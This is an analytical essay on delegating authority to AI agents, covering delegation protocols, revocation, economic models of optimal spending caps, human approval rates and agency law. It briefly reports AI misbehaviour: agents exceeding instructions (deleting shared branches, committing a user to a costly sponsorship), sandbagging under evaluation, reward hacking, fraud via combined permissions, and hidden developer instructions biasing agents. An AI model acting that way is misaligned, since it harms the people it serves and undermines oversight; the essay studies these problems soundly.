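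All this requires every order to pass through the ledger. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an organisation can impose controls on all its own agents, but not on all the agents in an environment it shares with other organisations. If an outside furnishing firm runs one of the sub-agents, the company could give that firm a fixed share of the budget, or require the firm to send its orders through the company's gateway.

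Authority can also grow through combinations that have nothing to do with money. In their threat model, Bucci and colleagues warn that a delegate may combine several grants to do more than any single grant was meant to allow. For instance, one sub-agent might have permission from the procurement team to register suppliers and from the finance team to pay them. It could then register a fictitious supplier and pay it. A spending ledger would cap the loss, but to prevent the fraud, the company needs a rule that no agent may hold both permissions.

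### Four recent proposals

Since January 2025, several groups have proposed systems of delegation designed for AI agents.

South and colleagues build on OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for logging in to one service with an account at another. The user logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there and signs a delegation token. The token refers to the identity records of both user and agent, and should include an expiry time or an address for checking whether it has been revoked. When one agent passes work to another, it describes the limits in ordinary language. The receiving agent replies with a structured version, such as read-only access to two columns of a financial dataset, and either the user or the first agent approves it. If the first agent approves it, the limits depend on how two language models interpret the description.

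*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, covers a wider range of questions, including how much discretion to hand over. It proposes that an agent pass on only the resources a sub-task needs, and that "meta-permissions" limit what the agent may grant to others. The purchasing agent, for example, might have permission to read supplier contracts but no meta-permission to let a sub-agent read them. In Hohfeld's terms, it would have a privilege but not the corresponding power.

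Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, add delegation to existing access rules and prove a theorem about the result. If agent a may perform action r on resource o, then some human u exists such that:

- u may perform r on o under the original rules;
- an unbroken chain of delegations leads from u to a, and every condition on it currently holds;
- a has an active session in a part of the organisation that covers o.

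An agent's access to a resource can therefore never exceed what some human could do. The theorem does not guarantee that authority narrows at each link, since the basic delegation record specifies who acts for whom but not for which actions. Limiting a grant to reading requires an extra condition. The check also takes the agent and the resource as inputs, but not the user who made the request. Suppose an agent serves two employees in the same department, and only one of them may see the salary budget. If the other asks for it, all three conditions can still hold, and the agent becomes a confused deputy.

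Blackburn and colleagues describe the Authority Protocol, ChainIT's payment-control system. A payment goes through only if ten conditions hold at that moment, including valid authority, a reservation and any required approvals. The system computes a digest, a short code that changes if the payee, the amount or another material detail changes. Each approval applies to only one digest. If a finance officer approves an agent's 8,000-euro order and the supplier's bank account then changes, the company needs a new approval. Her approval also does not raise the agent's standing limit for the next order.

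| Proposal | What it formalises | What it tests | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | The contents of identity and delegation tokens | Nothing | A trusted identity provider; accurate translation of limits into rules |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Nothing mathematical; it gives design principles in prose | Nothing | Reliable reputations, monitoring and verification |
| Ibrahim and Li | Delegation chains, with a proof that each starts from an authorised human | Speed, on synthetic data | Correct delegation records; a check on every access |
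| Blackburn and colleagues | The conditions for a payment, and limits on the age of cached information | Nothing | Uncompromised servers, keys and payment partners |

Ibrahim and Li measured how much their additions slow down access checks. They generated data resembling Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 stored relations, and ran 1,000 operations in each scenario. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds even in the largest scenario. The average rose more than the median, to as much as 2.2 times that of the original system, because a few checks were slow. These results suggest that a gateway could check a chain during a purchase. However, none of the four proposals tests whether the rules would contain an agent that tries to get around them. Only the Authority Protocol includes a mechanism for shared totals, and its worked example covers simultaneous requests from a single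 agent that is not allowed to delegate further, so it doesn't test the mechanism on a chain.

### Revoking authority in the middle of a task

Suppose the company revokes the purchasing agent's authority while the agent's two sub-agents are still shopping. In Ibrahim and Li's system, an administrator deletes the link from the company's representative to the purchasing agent. The sub-agents then fail their next check because no chain of delegation reaches them any more. But if a plant manager has separately delegated to one of the sub-agents, that sub-agent keeps whatever access the manager's chain supports. To stop it completely, the company has to find and cut every chain that reaches it.

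Stored answers delay a revocation, so Blackburn and colleagues accept a stored copy of the agent's status only if

current time − time of issue ≤ min(limit for the level of risk, limit in the policy).

If the limit is ten minutes and the copy dates from 10:00, an order at 10:08 would go through despite the revocation at 10:02. They list this among the protocol's remaining risks and require a live check for high-risk payments, such as those to a new payee. Bucci and colleagues note that even a live check leaves a race, because a request and a revocation can be under way at the same time. The company therefore needs a rule for deciding which came first. For example, it could honour an order if the ledger issued the payment credential before it recorded the revocation.

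Ending an agent's authority is also different from stopping the agent. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, points out that a customer may have the power to revoke an agent's mandate while a vendor has the power to shut the agent down. Shutting a sub-agent down immediately can leave the desks on order, the chairs unordered and part of the budget reserved. The company should therefore release unused reservations before it stops the sub-agents, as well as keep ledger access open until the last entry.

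A sub-agent's credential can remain valid after the reason for it disappears, if nobody revokes it. For example, an employee may find spare chairs in a storeroom, but the sub-agent can still buy new ones. Bucci and colleagues call this kind of action "ghost execution". Short expiry times limit it, and they also let the system delete its record of a revoked grant once the grant would have expired anyway. But a long task may then need several renewals, and a person who has to approve each one may stop reading the requests.

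### Passing on responsibility

The logic of "speaks for" can determine whether a supplier should accept a sub-agent's order, but it can't determine who is responsible if nobody records the order in the ledger. Ibrahim and Li take their definition of delegation from contract law, where delegating means transferring a duty to someone else, but their system stores only permissions.

In *A Logic of Delegation* (2010), Timothy Norman and Chris Reed analyse delegation as an instruction that makes its recipient responsible for something. They distinguish responsibility for an action from responsibility for a state of affairs. If the purchasing agent makes a sub-agent responsible for sending an order to supplier A, the sub-agent has finished once it sends the order. But if the sub-agent is responsible for having chairs in the office by Friday, it has to respond when supplier A cancels, and may need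 wider permissions to do so. A delegation record that lists only permissions does not show which kind of responsibility the sub-agent accepted.

Responsibility also needs a different rule from permission. A sub-agent may safely receive less authority than the purchasing agent has, but duties must not disappear as they pass down the chain. If D is the set of duties attached to the job, D₀ the duties that the purchasing agent keeps and D₁ and D₂ those it gives to its sub-agents, then

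D ⊆ D₀ ∪ D₁ ∪ D₂.

If each sub-agent has a duty to buy furniture but neither has a duty to record the orders, the purchasing agent must keep the duty to record them and have access to the details it needs to do so.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility follow the chain of agreements. If A delegates to B and B to C, B checks C's work, sends A a signed report on it and answers to A for any failure. B can seek compensation from C under their agreement. Since A may be unable to inspect a long chain, they suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

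An agent cannot pay damages, so a person or company has to be liable for the harm it causes. Bucci and colleagues suggest the person who set the task or the provider of the agent or its model, though they doubt that it is fair to blame someone whose instructions were harmless. The company's procurement team can take responsibility for its own agents, but if an outside firm runs a sub-agent in the chain, the delegation record should name that firm, because the sub-agent may have existed for only a few seconds.

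## How much discretion should a principal hand over?

A principal should hand over more discretion when the delegate wants nearly the same things as the principal and knows more about the decision. Attenuation keeps the purchasing agent's 5,000-euro limit from growing along a chain of delegation, but it doesn't determine whether the limit should be 5,000 euros, 500 or 50,000. Economists have formalized the advice about discretion in models, one of which can be used to calculate the best spending limit.

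### Employment as accepted authority

Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, built the first mathematical model of authority at work by comparing two contracts. In a sales contract, the seller promises a particular thing at a particular price, whereas in an employment contract, the worker lets the employer choose the tasks later, within a range that Simon called the worker's "area of acceptance". An employer who needs letters typed today and files sorted tomorrow can then assign both tasks without negotiating a new contract. Simon used the model to work out when an employment contract is better than a sales contract, and what limits on the employer's authority are rational.

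Tomašev and colleagues apply a related idea to AI, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions that a delegate carries out without deliberating. In current systems, safety filters and system instructions define this range. An agent with a wide zone might follow an instruction to order 400 chairs for an office of 40 people because no rule forbids it, and every further agent in the chain might pass the mistake on. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question instructions that are allowed but ambiguous in context.

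Simon's range limits what an employer may ask for. A later model covers limits on the choices of whoever does the work, such as a spending limit.

### Holmström's delegation problem

The Finnish economist Bengt Holmström posed the delegation problem in 1977. The delegate knows the circumstances of a decision and the principal does not, but the delegate's preferences differ from the principal's. The principal cannot pay for good choices. It can only decide which choices to allow. As a recent survey, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), formulates the problem, the principal looks for the set of allowed actions, here called A, that achieves

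max E[u_P(y\*(θ), θ)], where y\*(θ) is the action in A that maximises u_D(y, θ).

Here θ stands for the circumstances, y for the action, u_P and u_D for the payoffs of the principal and the delegate, and E for the average over circumstances. A larger set of permitted actions gives the delegate more room to use its knowledge, but also to follow its own preferences.

In the standard case, the best action for the principal equals θ, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The delegate always prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the one it prefers.

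Suppose the principal allows any action up to a cap c. While θ is below c − b, the delegate takes its favourite action and the principal loses b². Above that point, the delegate chooses c and the principal loses (c − θ)². Averaging over θ gives

expected loss = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3.

The derivative with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. The best cap is therefore 1 − b, provided b is at most 0.5.

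For b = 0.25, the cap is 0.75. In the lower half of the range, the delegate overshoots by 0.25, adding 0.5 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.031 to the expected loss. In the upper half, it always chooses 0.75, adding 2 × 0.25³ / 3 ≈ 0.010. The total is about 0.042. With free choice, the delegate always overshoots by 0.25, so the loss is 0.25² = 0.0625. If the principal ignores the delegate and fixes the action at 0.5, the loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

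| Bias b | Best cap | Loss with cap | Loss with free choice | Loss with fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.042 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that no other binding rule does better in this case, even one that picks actions partly at random. Once b exceeds 0.5, the principal can't benefit from the delegate's knowledge and should fix the action.

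### From the cap to a spending limit

Suppose the right amount for a purchase is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6,000 euros, and the purchasing agent tends to spend 1,000 euros too much. The best limit is then 6,000 − 1,000 = 5,000 euros. This limit takes effect whenever the right amount is above 4,000 euros, and the right amount in those cases averages 5,000. When amounts are not evenly spread, the limit should still equal the average right amount among the purchases it affects.

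Real purchases usually include many small orders and few large ones. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, use a condition under which a simple cap is still best. For a constant bias b, the frequency f of right amounts must not fall too steeply:

f′(θ) / f(θ) > −1/b.

If f falls by about two thirds with every additional 2,000 euros, the condition holds for any bias below 2,000. If f falls more steeply than the condition allows, the best set may have gaps. Gaps also appear when only a few situations are possible. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) compares this to a judge who tells jurors not to convict on a lesser charge as a compromise. A company might similarly allow a basic printer or a large one but not a middle model, because an agent that prefers better equipment would buy the middle model when the basic one was enough.

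Holmström's model leaves out some practical reasons for limiting an agent. Under the model, an unbiased agent would get no limit that constrained it, but it might still misread a price, or somebody might steal its credential. A cap at the largest amount the company could plausibly need limits the damage in both cases without blocking any correct purchase.

The limit also has to cover the whole decision. In Holmström's model, the delegate chooses only one action, so it cannot avoid a cap by acting twice. An agent whose limit applies to each order can split a purchase into two orders. The calculation of the best cap then no longer applies, unless the company adds up orders that belong to the same purchase.

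### Formal and real authority

Above the limit, the finance officer has the right to decide, but whether she really makes the decision depends on what she knows. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A person who has formal authority but lacks information will often do better to accept a well-informed subordinate's proposal, and the subordinate then has real authority.

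In their model, the principal and the delegate can choose one of several projects, or none. At first neither knows which projects are good. With effort, the principal learns this with probability p and the delegate with probability q. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the delegate's favourite is worth V to him. If the delegate's favourite goes ahead, she gets αB on average, and if hers goes ahead, he gets βV. α and β, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how well their interests agree. Effort reduces the principal's payoff by g_P(p) and the delegate's by g_D(q).

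| Who has formal authority | Principal's payoff | Delegate's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | pB + (1 − p)qαB − g_P(p) | pβV + (1 − p)qV − g_D(q) |
| Delegate | qαB + (1 − q)pB − g_P(p) | qV + (1 − q)pβV − g_D(q) |

In the first row, an informed principal picks her favourite project. An uninformed principal approves whatever an informed delegate suggests, because αB is better than nothing and a project chosen blindly might be disastrous. In the second row, the delegate decides if he is informed and otherwise follows the principal's advice.

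If both parties' efforts stay the same, the principal's right to decide is worth pq(1 − α)B, the difference between her two payoffs. Suppose the best machine would bring the company a gain of 1,000 euros. The purchasing agent finds its own favourite in 90% of cases, and that favourite is worth 80% as much as the best one. If the finance officer knows the market well enough to identify the best machine in 10% of cases, her right to decide is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 18 euros per order. If she can identify it in 60% of cases, the right is worth 108 euros. The company has to compare these sums with the cost of her time.

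Overload and urgency both lower p. An officer with less time for each request endorses more second-best proposals. She can also lose control before a request reaches her. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI, points out that a system can acquire real authority by choosing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still sign off. An officer who carefully compares three machines that the agent has selected may never learn of a fourth.

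### How often do people approve?

The best published figures on how often users approve an agent's requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate was 97% by August 2026. Anthropic attributes such rates partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop reading them closely.

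Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people aren't paying attention. A better test is whether they catch the dangerous ones. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, without running it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

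The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own files might do better. But the artificial setting would not by itself explain why testers caught fewer commands as sessions went on. Anthropic also used the results to justify changing its product so that the classifier now reviews actions in place of the user by default. In an earlier trial, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Usually it recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to the action.

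These results expose a gap in Aghion and Tirole's reasoning. In their basic model, an uninformed principal can rationally approve the delegate's favourite project because it always brings her some benefit, but a command proposed by an AI agent can do great harm. They also discuss a variant in which one project would cause a loss. In that case, an uninformed principal can still use her right to decide by refusing every proposal until the delegate provides verifiable information that rules out the harmful project. A finance officer could likewise refuse to consider an agent's order until the approval system has fetched the supplier's registration and bank details from an independent source, rather than rely on the agent's reassuring summary.

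Many users have handed over formal authority as well. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Yet users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. One reason may be that plans are easier to improve, but users also know more about the purpose of the work than about the effects of a particular command. The finance officer might have more real control if she approved a monthly purchasing plan and saw only the orders that departed from it.

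### Fewer approvals, or later ones

Surapani and colleagues regard the right number of prompts as an unsolved problem. People approve mechanically when there are too many, and when there are too few, a person may not be consulted until after an irreversible step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It would relax the requirements for agents that prove reliable, much as Holmström's model gives a less biased delegate a wider range. But a long record of approvals is weak evidence of reliability if people approved without reading the prompts.

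Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement called contingent delegation. The delegate acts without prior approval, and the principal can reverse the decision afterwards at a cost. She will do so only if the mistake costs more than the reversal. If a supplier charges 200 euros to cancel an order, the finance officer would let a 50-euro mistake stand but cancel a purchase that wasted 2,000 euros. She could then concentrate on the more expensive mistakes, as long as she finds them before the cancellation period ends. Contingent delegation is unsuitable for irreversible actions, such as sending bank details to a stranger.

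### Where a machine's bias comes from

A purchasing program can have the kind of bias these models describe even though it has no taste for expensive machines. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains how. It starts from the economists' ideal of a complete contract, which would specify the delegate's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write such a contract, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify every fact. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because it does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop.

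A reward function, the numerical score that designers use to train an AI system, has gaps for similar reasons. OpenAI once trained a system to earn points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to go in circles hitting the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. This behavior came from the difference between the score and what the designers wanted, not from any interest of the system's own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such a system "weakly strategic", meaning that it optimizes its stated reward even where that reduces the value to its designers. A system can be weakly strategic without being able to manipulate people or rewrite its own goals.

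Designers may also leave a contract incomplete on purpose, because they expect to know more later. A company might set its agent's limit at 5,000 euros for three months and then revise it, or leave unusual cases to the finance officer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom supply implied terms. They would like AI systems to be able to fill gaps the same way.

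Language models can often fill gaps in an instruction because they learn from text full of the relevant customs, but doing so means using discretion. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and the agent tried to delete branches on a shared server. The user may have meant only the local copies. When an instruction leaves such a gap, Anthropic's classifier treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

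### Testing the models on software

Holmström assumes that the principal knows the size of the agent's bias. A company could estimate a purchasing agent's bias by running the same AI model on a thousand past purchases and comparing the amounts it chose with the right ones, which would be hard to do with an employee. But an update to the model may change the bias. Tomašev and colleagues also cite experiments in which models recognise that they are being evaluated or deliberately underperform, so the bias measured in a test may differ from the bias in real purchases.

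The harm from a wrong estimate depends on the direction of the error. If the company sets the cap at 0.9 and the true bias is 0.25, the expected loss is 0.046, compared with 0.0625 with no cap. If it sets the cap at 0.75 and the true bias is only 0.1, the expected loss is 0.012, which is higher than the 0.010 with no cap.

The assumption of costly effort transfers less well. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a delegate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, because he may not get his favourite project. He chooses q so that

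(1 − p)V = g′_D(q) if the principal decides, and (1 − βp)V = g′_D(q) if he does.

The left side is larger in the second case whenever β is below 1, so he works harder. This gain in initiative is a main reason for giving people the final say, but it doesn't apply to an AI purchasing agent. The agent gets no private benefit V from its preferred machine, the company pays for its computing time, and its developers can set how long it searches whether or not an officer may overrule it. Aghion and Tirole's other main reason, that people accept a job more readily if they control the matters they care about, doesn't apply to software either. The main reasons to give an AI agent the final say are therefore to save the officer's time and avoid delay.

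Ball and Gao study a delegate who must spend effort to learn the facts. The principal may do best to forbid the action the delegate would choose without investigating, which gives him a reason to investigate. A small bias in the delegate's preferences can even help, because the principal can then forbid his preferred uninformed choice and still allow her own. With a software agent, the company can require investigation more directly by withholding the order tool until the agent has collected three quotations.

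Private benefits can return through the firm that provides the agent. For example, a marketplace might supply a purchasing agent that favours sellers who pay commission. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a study of taxation, includes such third-party objectives in its model of how AI systems carry out their users' wishes. The bias then comes from a business that responds to payments and contract terms, so the company using the agent can counter it with ordinary incentives for the provider. A bonus paid to the agent itself would have no obvious effect. Holmström's approach needs no bonus, so it is easier to apply to software than models of performance pay, but it does need the agent to choose predictably from the options it is permitted.

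An agent may also share the company's goals and still hold mistaken beliefs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) asks when a principal should delegate to such an agent. It proves that delegating is at least as good as any fixed choice in *every* possible decision only if the principal "totally trusts" the agent. This means that for any quantity X and any threshold t,

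learning that the agent's estimate of X is t or higher would bring the principal's own estimate to t or higher.

Suppose the purchasing agent predicts a saving of at least 500 euros whenever it recommends a new supplier, but the average saving in those cases is 300 euros. The company then cannot totally trust the agent. It may still be sensible for the company to let the agent choose among known suppliers, where its predictions are better. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* develops conditions weaker than total trust for such limited delegation. The result counts against giving an agent the same autonomy in all its work, because it can deserve discretion over one type of decision and not another.

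### Control over an account

Incomplete contracts also raise the question of who decides what they leave open. *Delegation Rights* models this question for an agent that operates its user's account on somebody else's platform, such as a company's purchasing agent logged in to a supplier's website. The company invests in its workflow, the agent's provider adapts the software to the site, and the supplier invests in security, all before they know how the agent will be used.

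If the supplier can block automated access at will, it can wait until the others have spent their money and then demand a share of the gains. The others expect this, so they invest too little. An unconditional right for the company to use an agent eases that problem, but leaves the provider with too little reason to prevent harm to the supplier or to other customers. *Delegation Rights* proposes that the supplier must admit agents that meet a verifiable standard, including clear authorisation, revocability and audit records, and may refuse the rest. This arrangement wastes less value than either extreme in the paper's simulations, which use illustrative numbers and do not estimate any real dispute.

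## What does the law of agency say about authority, and does it cover software?

The law of agency determines when a representative's act binds the principal, and it does not count software as a representative. American courts often follow the summary in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes its definition, under which agency arises when one person agrees to have another act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Civil-law countries have their own rules on representation, so a European court might reach some of the results below on different grounds.

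The scheme was made for people, so suppose a human buyer does the purchasing agent's job under the same 5,000-euro limit and orders the 8,000-euro machine without the finance officer's approval.

### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

The buyer has actual authority if, when he places the order, he reasonably believes from the company's words and conduct toward him that it wants him to place it. The authority is express if the company has spelled it out, as it has for orders up to 5,000 euros. It is implied for acts that are necessary or incidental to his task, such as arranging delivery of the chairs he has bought. Implied authority cannot override a clear limit, but the company's conduct can loosen the limit. If the officer has knowingly let ten similar orders pass, the buyer may reasonably conclude that she no longer insists on approving them.

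Apparent authority exists if the supplier reasonably believes that the buyer may place the order, and that belief comes from something the company said or did. The buyer's own assurance is not enough. If the company introduced him to the supplier as its head of purchasing and never mentioned a limit, it may have to pay for the machine. In Hohfeld's terms, the buyer then has a power that he has no privilege to use.

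A company can ratify an unauthorized order after the buyer places it. If the company learns how he ordered the machine and keeps it anyway, the law treats the order as if it had been authorized from the start. To ratify, the company must know the material facts, accept the whole order, and act before the supplier withdraws.

The buyer might instead ask an outside purchasing firm to place the order. The Restatement calls such a firm a subagent. The buyer may appoint one only if he has actual or apparent authority to do so, and he is responsible to the company for what the firm does.

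Whichever of these applies, the buyer has a duty to the company to act only within his *actual* authority.

| Ground | Facts that would support it | Effect on the company | Position of the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express authority | The officer's approval, which is missing | Not bound on this ground | In breach, unless he had implied authority |
| Implied authority | The officer has knowingly let similar orders pass | Must pay | Has kept his duty |
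| Apparent authority | The company introduced him as head of purchasing | Must pay | In breach, and may owe the company its loss |
| Ratification | The company learns the facts and keeps the machine | Must pay | Usually owes nothing for exceeding his limit |
| Subagency | An outside firm orders at his request | Must pay only if another ground applies | Answers for the firm's conduct |

If no ground applies, the supplier has no contract with the company. The supplier can usually claim its loss from the buyer instead, because a person who purports to act for a company implicitly promises that he has the power to do so.

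### What the supplier believed

Ordinary access control has no counterpart to apparent authority. A policy engine does not evaluate what the supplier believes. This hardly matters for a file or a database, because a refused request changes nothing. But a contract has a second party, and the law protects that party's reasonable reliance on appearances. The company can therefore owe 8,000 euros for an order that its policy engine would have denied, if the order reaches the supplier by another route.

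Apparent authority can also grow while the policy file stays the same. Each time the accounts department pays for an order above the limit without protest, the supplier has more reason to believe that such orders are authorized. The department may not know about the limit, and the finance director may never learn that these payments have weakened it.

Revocation also works differently, because deleting the buyer from the register of authorised staff does not notify the supplier, and his apparent authority lasts until the supplier can no longer reasonably believe in it. A complete revocation procedure would therefore include notifying suppliers as well as cancelling credentials. Stating the limit in every supply contract would be easier, because a supplier that has read that the limit is 5,000 euros can hardly claim to have believed the buyer was authorised to spend 8,000.

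### A program as an instrument

The Restatement treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" (quoted in Wu 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*). A program has no legal capacity to hold rights or incur obligations, so it cannot be an agent, a subagent or a principal in the legal sense. Strictly speaking, the purchasing agent has no authority that it could exceed. When it sends an order, the company is using a program to send that order.

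This probably helps the supplier. The supplier may have to show that the company made a human buyer look authorised, but if a program placed the order, the supplier could argue that the order was the company's own message and that any reasonable supplier would have taken it as such. The company would have a weak reply if it relied on an internal limit that the supplier never saw.

Electronic-transactions law also rules out the defence that no human being agreed to anything. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute of 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without human review. Despite the name, the Act treats the program as a tool. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 contains a similar rule, but only if the program's action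 is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Neither statute settles in detail which actions are attributable to that person when a program departs from its instructions.

Under the United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), the other party may not rely on an automated action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, this. The rule might apply to an order for 400 machines at 8,000 euros each, but would be unlikely to apply to an order for one. A model law has force only in countries that enact it.

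When software makes an unwanted commitment, the person or company using it tends to bear the cost. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer, and the airline was held liable. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites this as an example of a commercial mistake by software. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a case closer to the purchasing example. A man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

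Yao thinks the agent's instructions covered arranging access but not committing the man to a large payment. If a human assistant had made the deal, the organisers would have needed to point to something the man himself had done to suggest that the assistant could spend that much. He paid to settle the matter, so there was no ruling on whether the same test applies to a program.

### What agency law can offer

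Kolt thinks agency law is useful for AI agents, as do Desai and Riedl, but they use it differently. Kolt combines it with the economic theory of delegation. He thinks economics is better at showing the structure of the problem, and the common law can supply principles for dealing with it. His example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The instruction does not settle which websites the agent may use, when it must ask the user for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Agency law has long dealt with these questions under the headings of authority, the duty to inform and delegation.

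Kolt is less hopeful about the usual remedies. He argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and assign liability for them.

Desai and Riedl reject applying agency law directly to software. They treat it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to computer science for ways to do so. One is the application programming interface (API), the fixed set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. A call outside that set fails, whereas a human buyer can exceed his authority and face the consequences later. Desai and Riedl consider such limits arguably stronger than the discipline that law imposes on people.

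The argument is convincing for agents that work through an API, but many do not. Kolt describes OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, which types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser much as a person would. The company's own interface limits do not constrain such an agent.

Loyalty is harder to build into an interface. A human representative who secretly takes a commission from a supplier breaches a duty to act for the principal's benefit. Desai and Riedl find no equivalent in current computer science of this duty or of the rules on conflicts of interest, and they want developers to include both in alignment training. Their proposal depends on that training because an order for 4,900 euros passes the same checks whether the agent chose the supplier for its prices or for the commission it pays.

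The disloyalty may also come from the developer. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shopping agent whose developer uses hidden instructions to favour retailers that share revenue. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing the agent after the user has started using it. In her view, they fit none of agency law's categories, so courts lack a clear basis for imposing duties on them. She would adapt the duty of loyalty to cover them.

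Another objection concerns intention. Actual authority depends on what the representative reasonably believed, and Yao argues that current AI systems do not form shared intentions with their users, even if their behaviour resembles cooperation. A court could avoid this question by asking what a reasonable person with the same instructions would have understood. Yao proposes that courts use the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from the task its user had authorised. This approach works for contracts but is harder to apply to accidents and other wrongs. An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee has committed a wrong, and O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that a program without legal duties cannot violate any.

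Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands supports Kolt's view on monitoring, at least for approval of single actions. Desai and Riedl propose that the agent explain its plan before acting, so that the user can catch mistakes. Anthropic's figures show a higher rejection rate for plans, which gives this idea some support, although a rejected plan is not necessarily harmful.

### Amazon against Perplexity

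Agency law determines whether an agent acts for its user, but it does not generally require anyone else to deal with that agent. A lawsuit between Amazon and Perplexity illustrates the difference. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's own account. The users had consented to this, but Amazon had refused to allow it.

PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version designed to evade it. Amazon sued in November, relying mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, which imposes criminal and civil liability on anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation.

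On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's assistant out of Amazon's protected systems during the case. The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit* explains that she found a user's permission does not necessarily amount to authorisation from Amazon. She followed a 2016 decision that a rival social network needed permission from both Facebook's users and Facebook. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order eight days later, before it took effect.

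On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the anti-hacking statute because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Treating the assistant as a tool protected Perplexity, which made it, because the user was then the only person who had accessed Amazon's computers.

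The ruling is narrow. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and it noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. The assistant in this case ran on the user's own machine, and Wu notes that the court left open whether a provider with more control over its agent might itself access a platform's servers.

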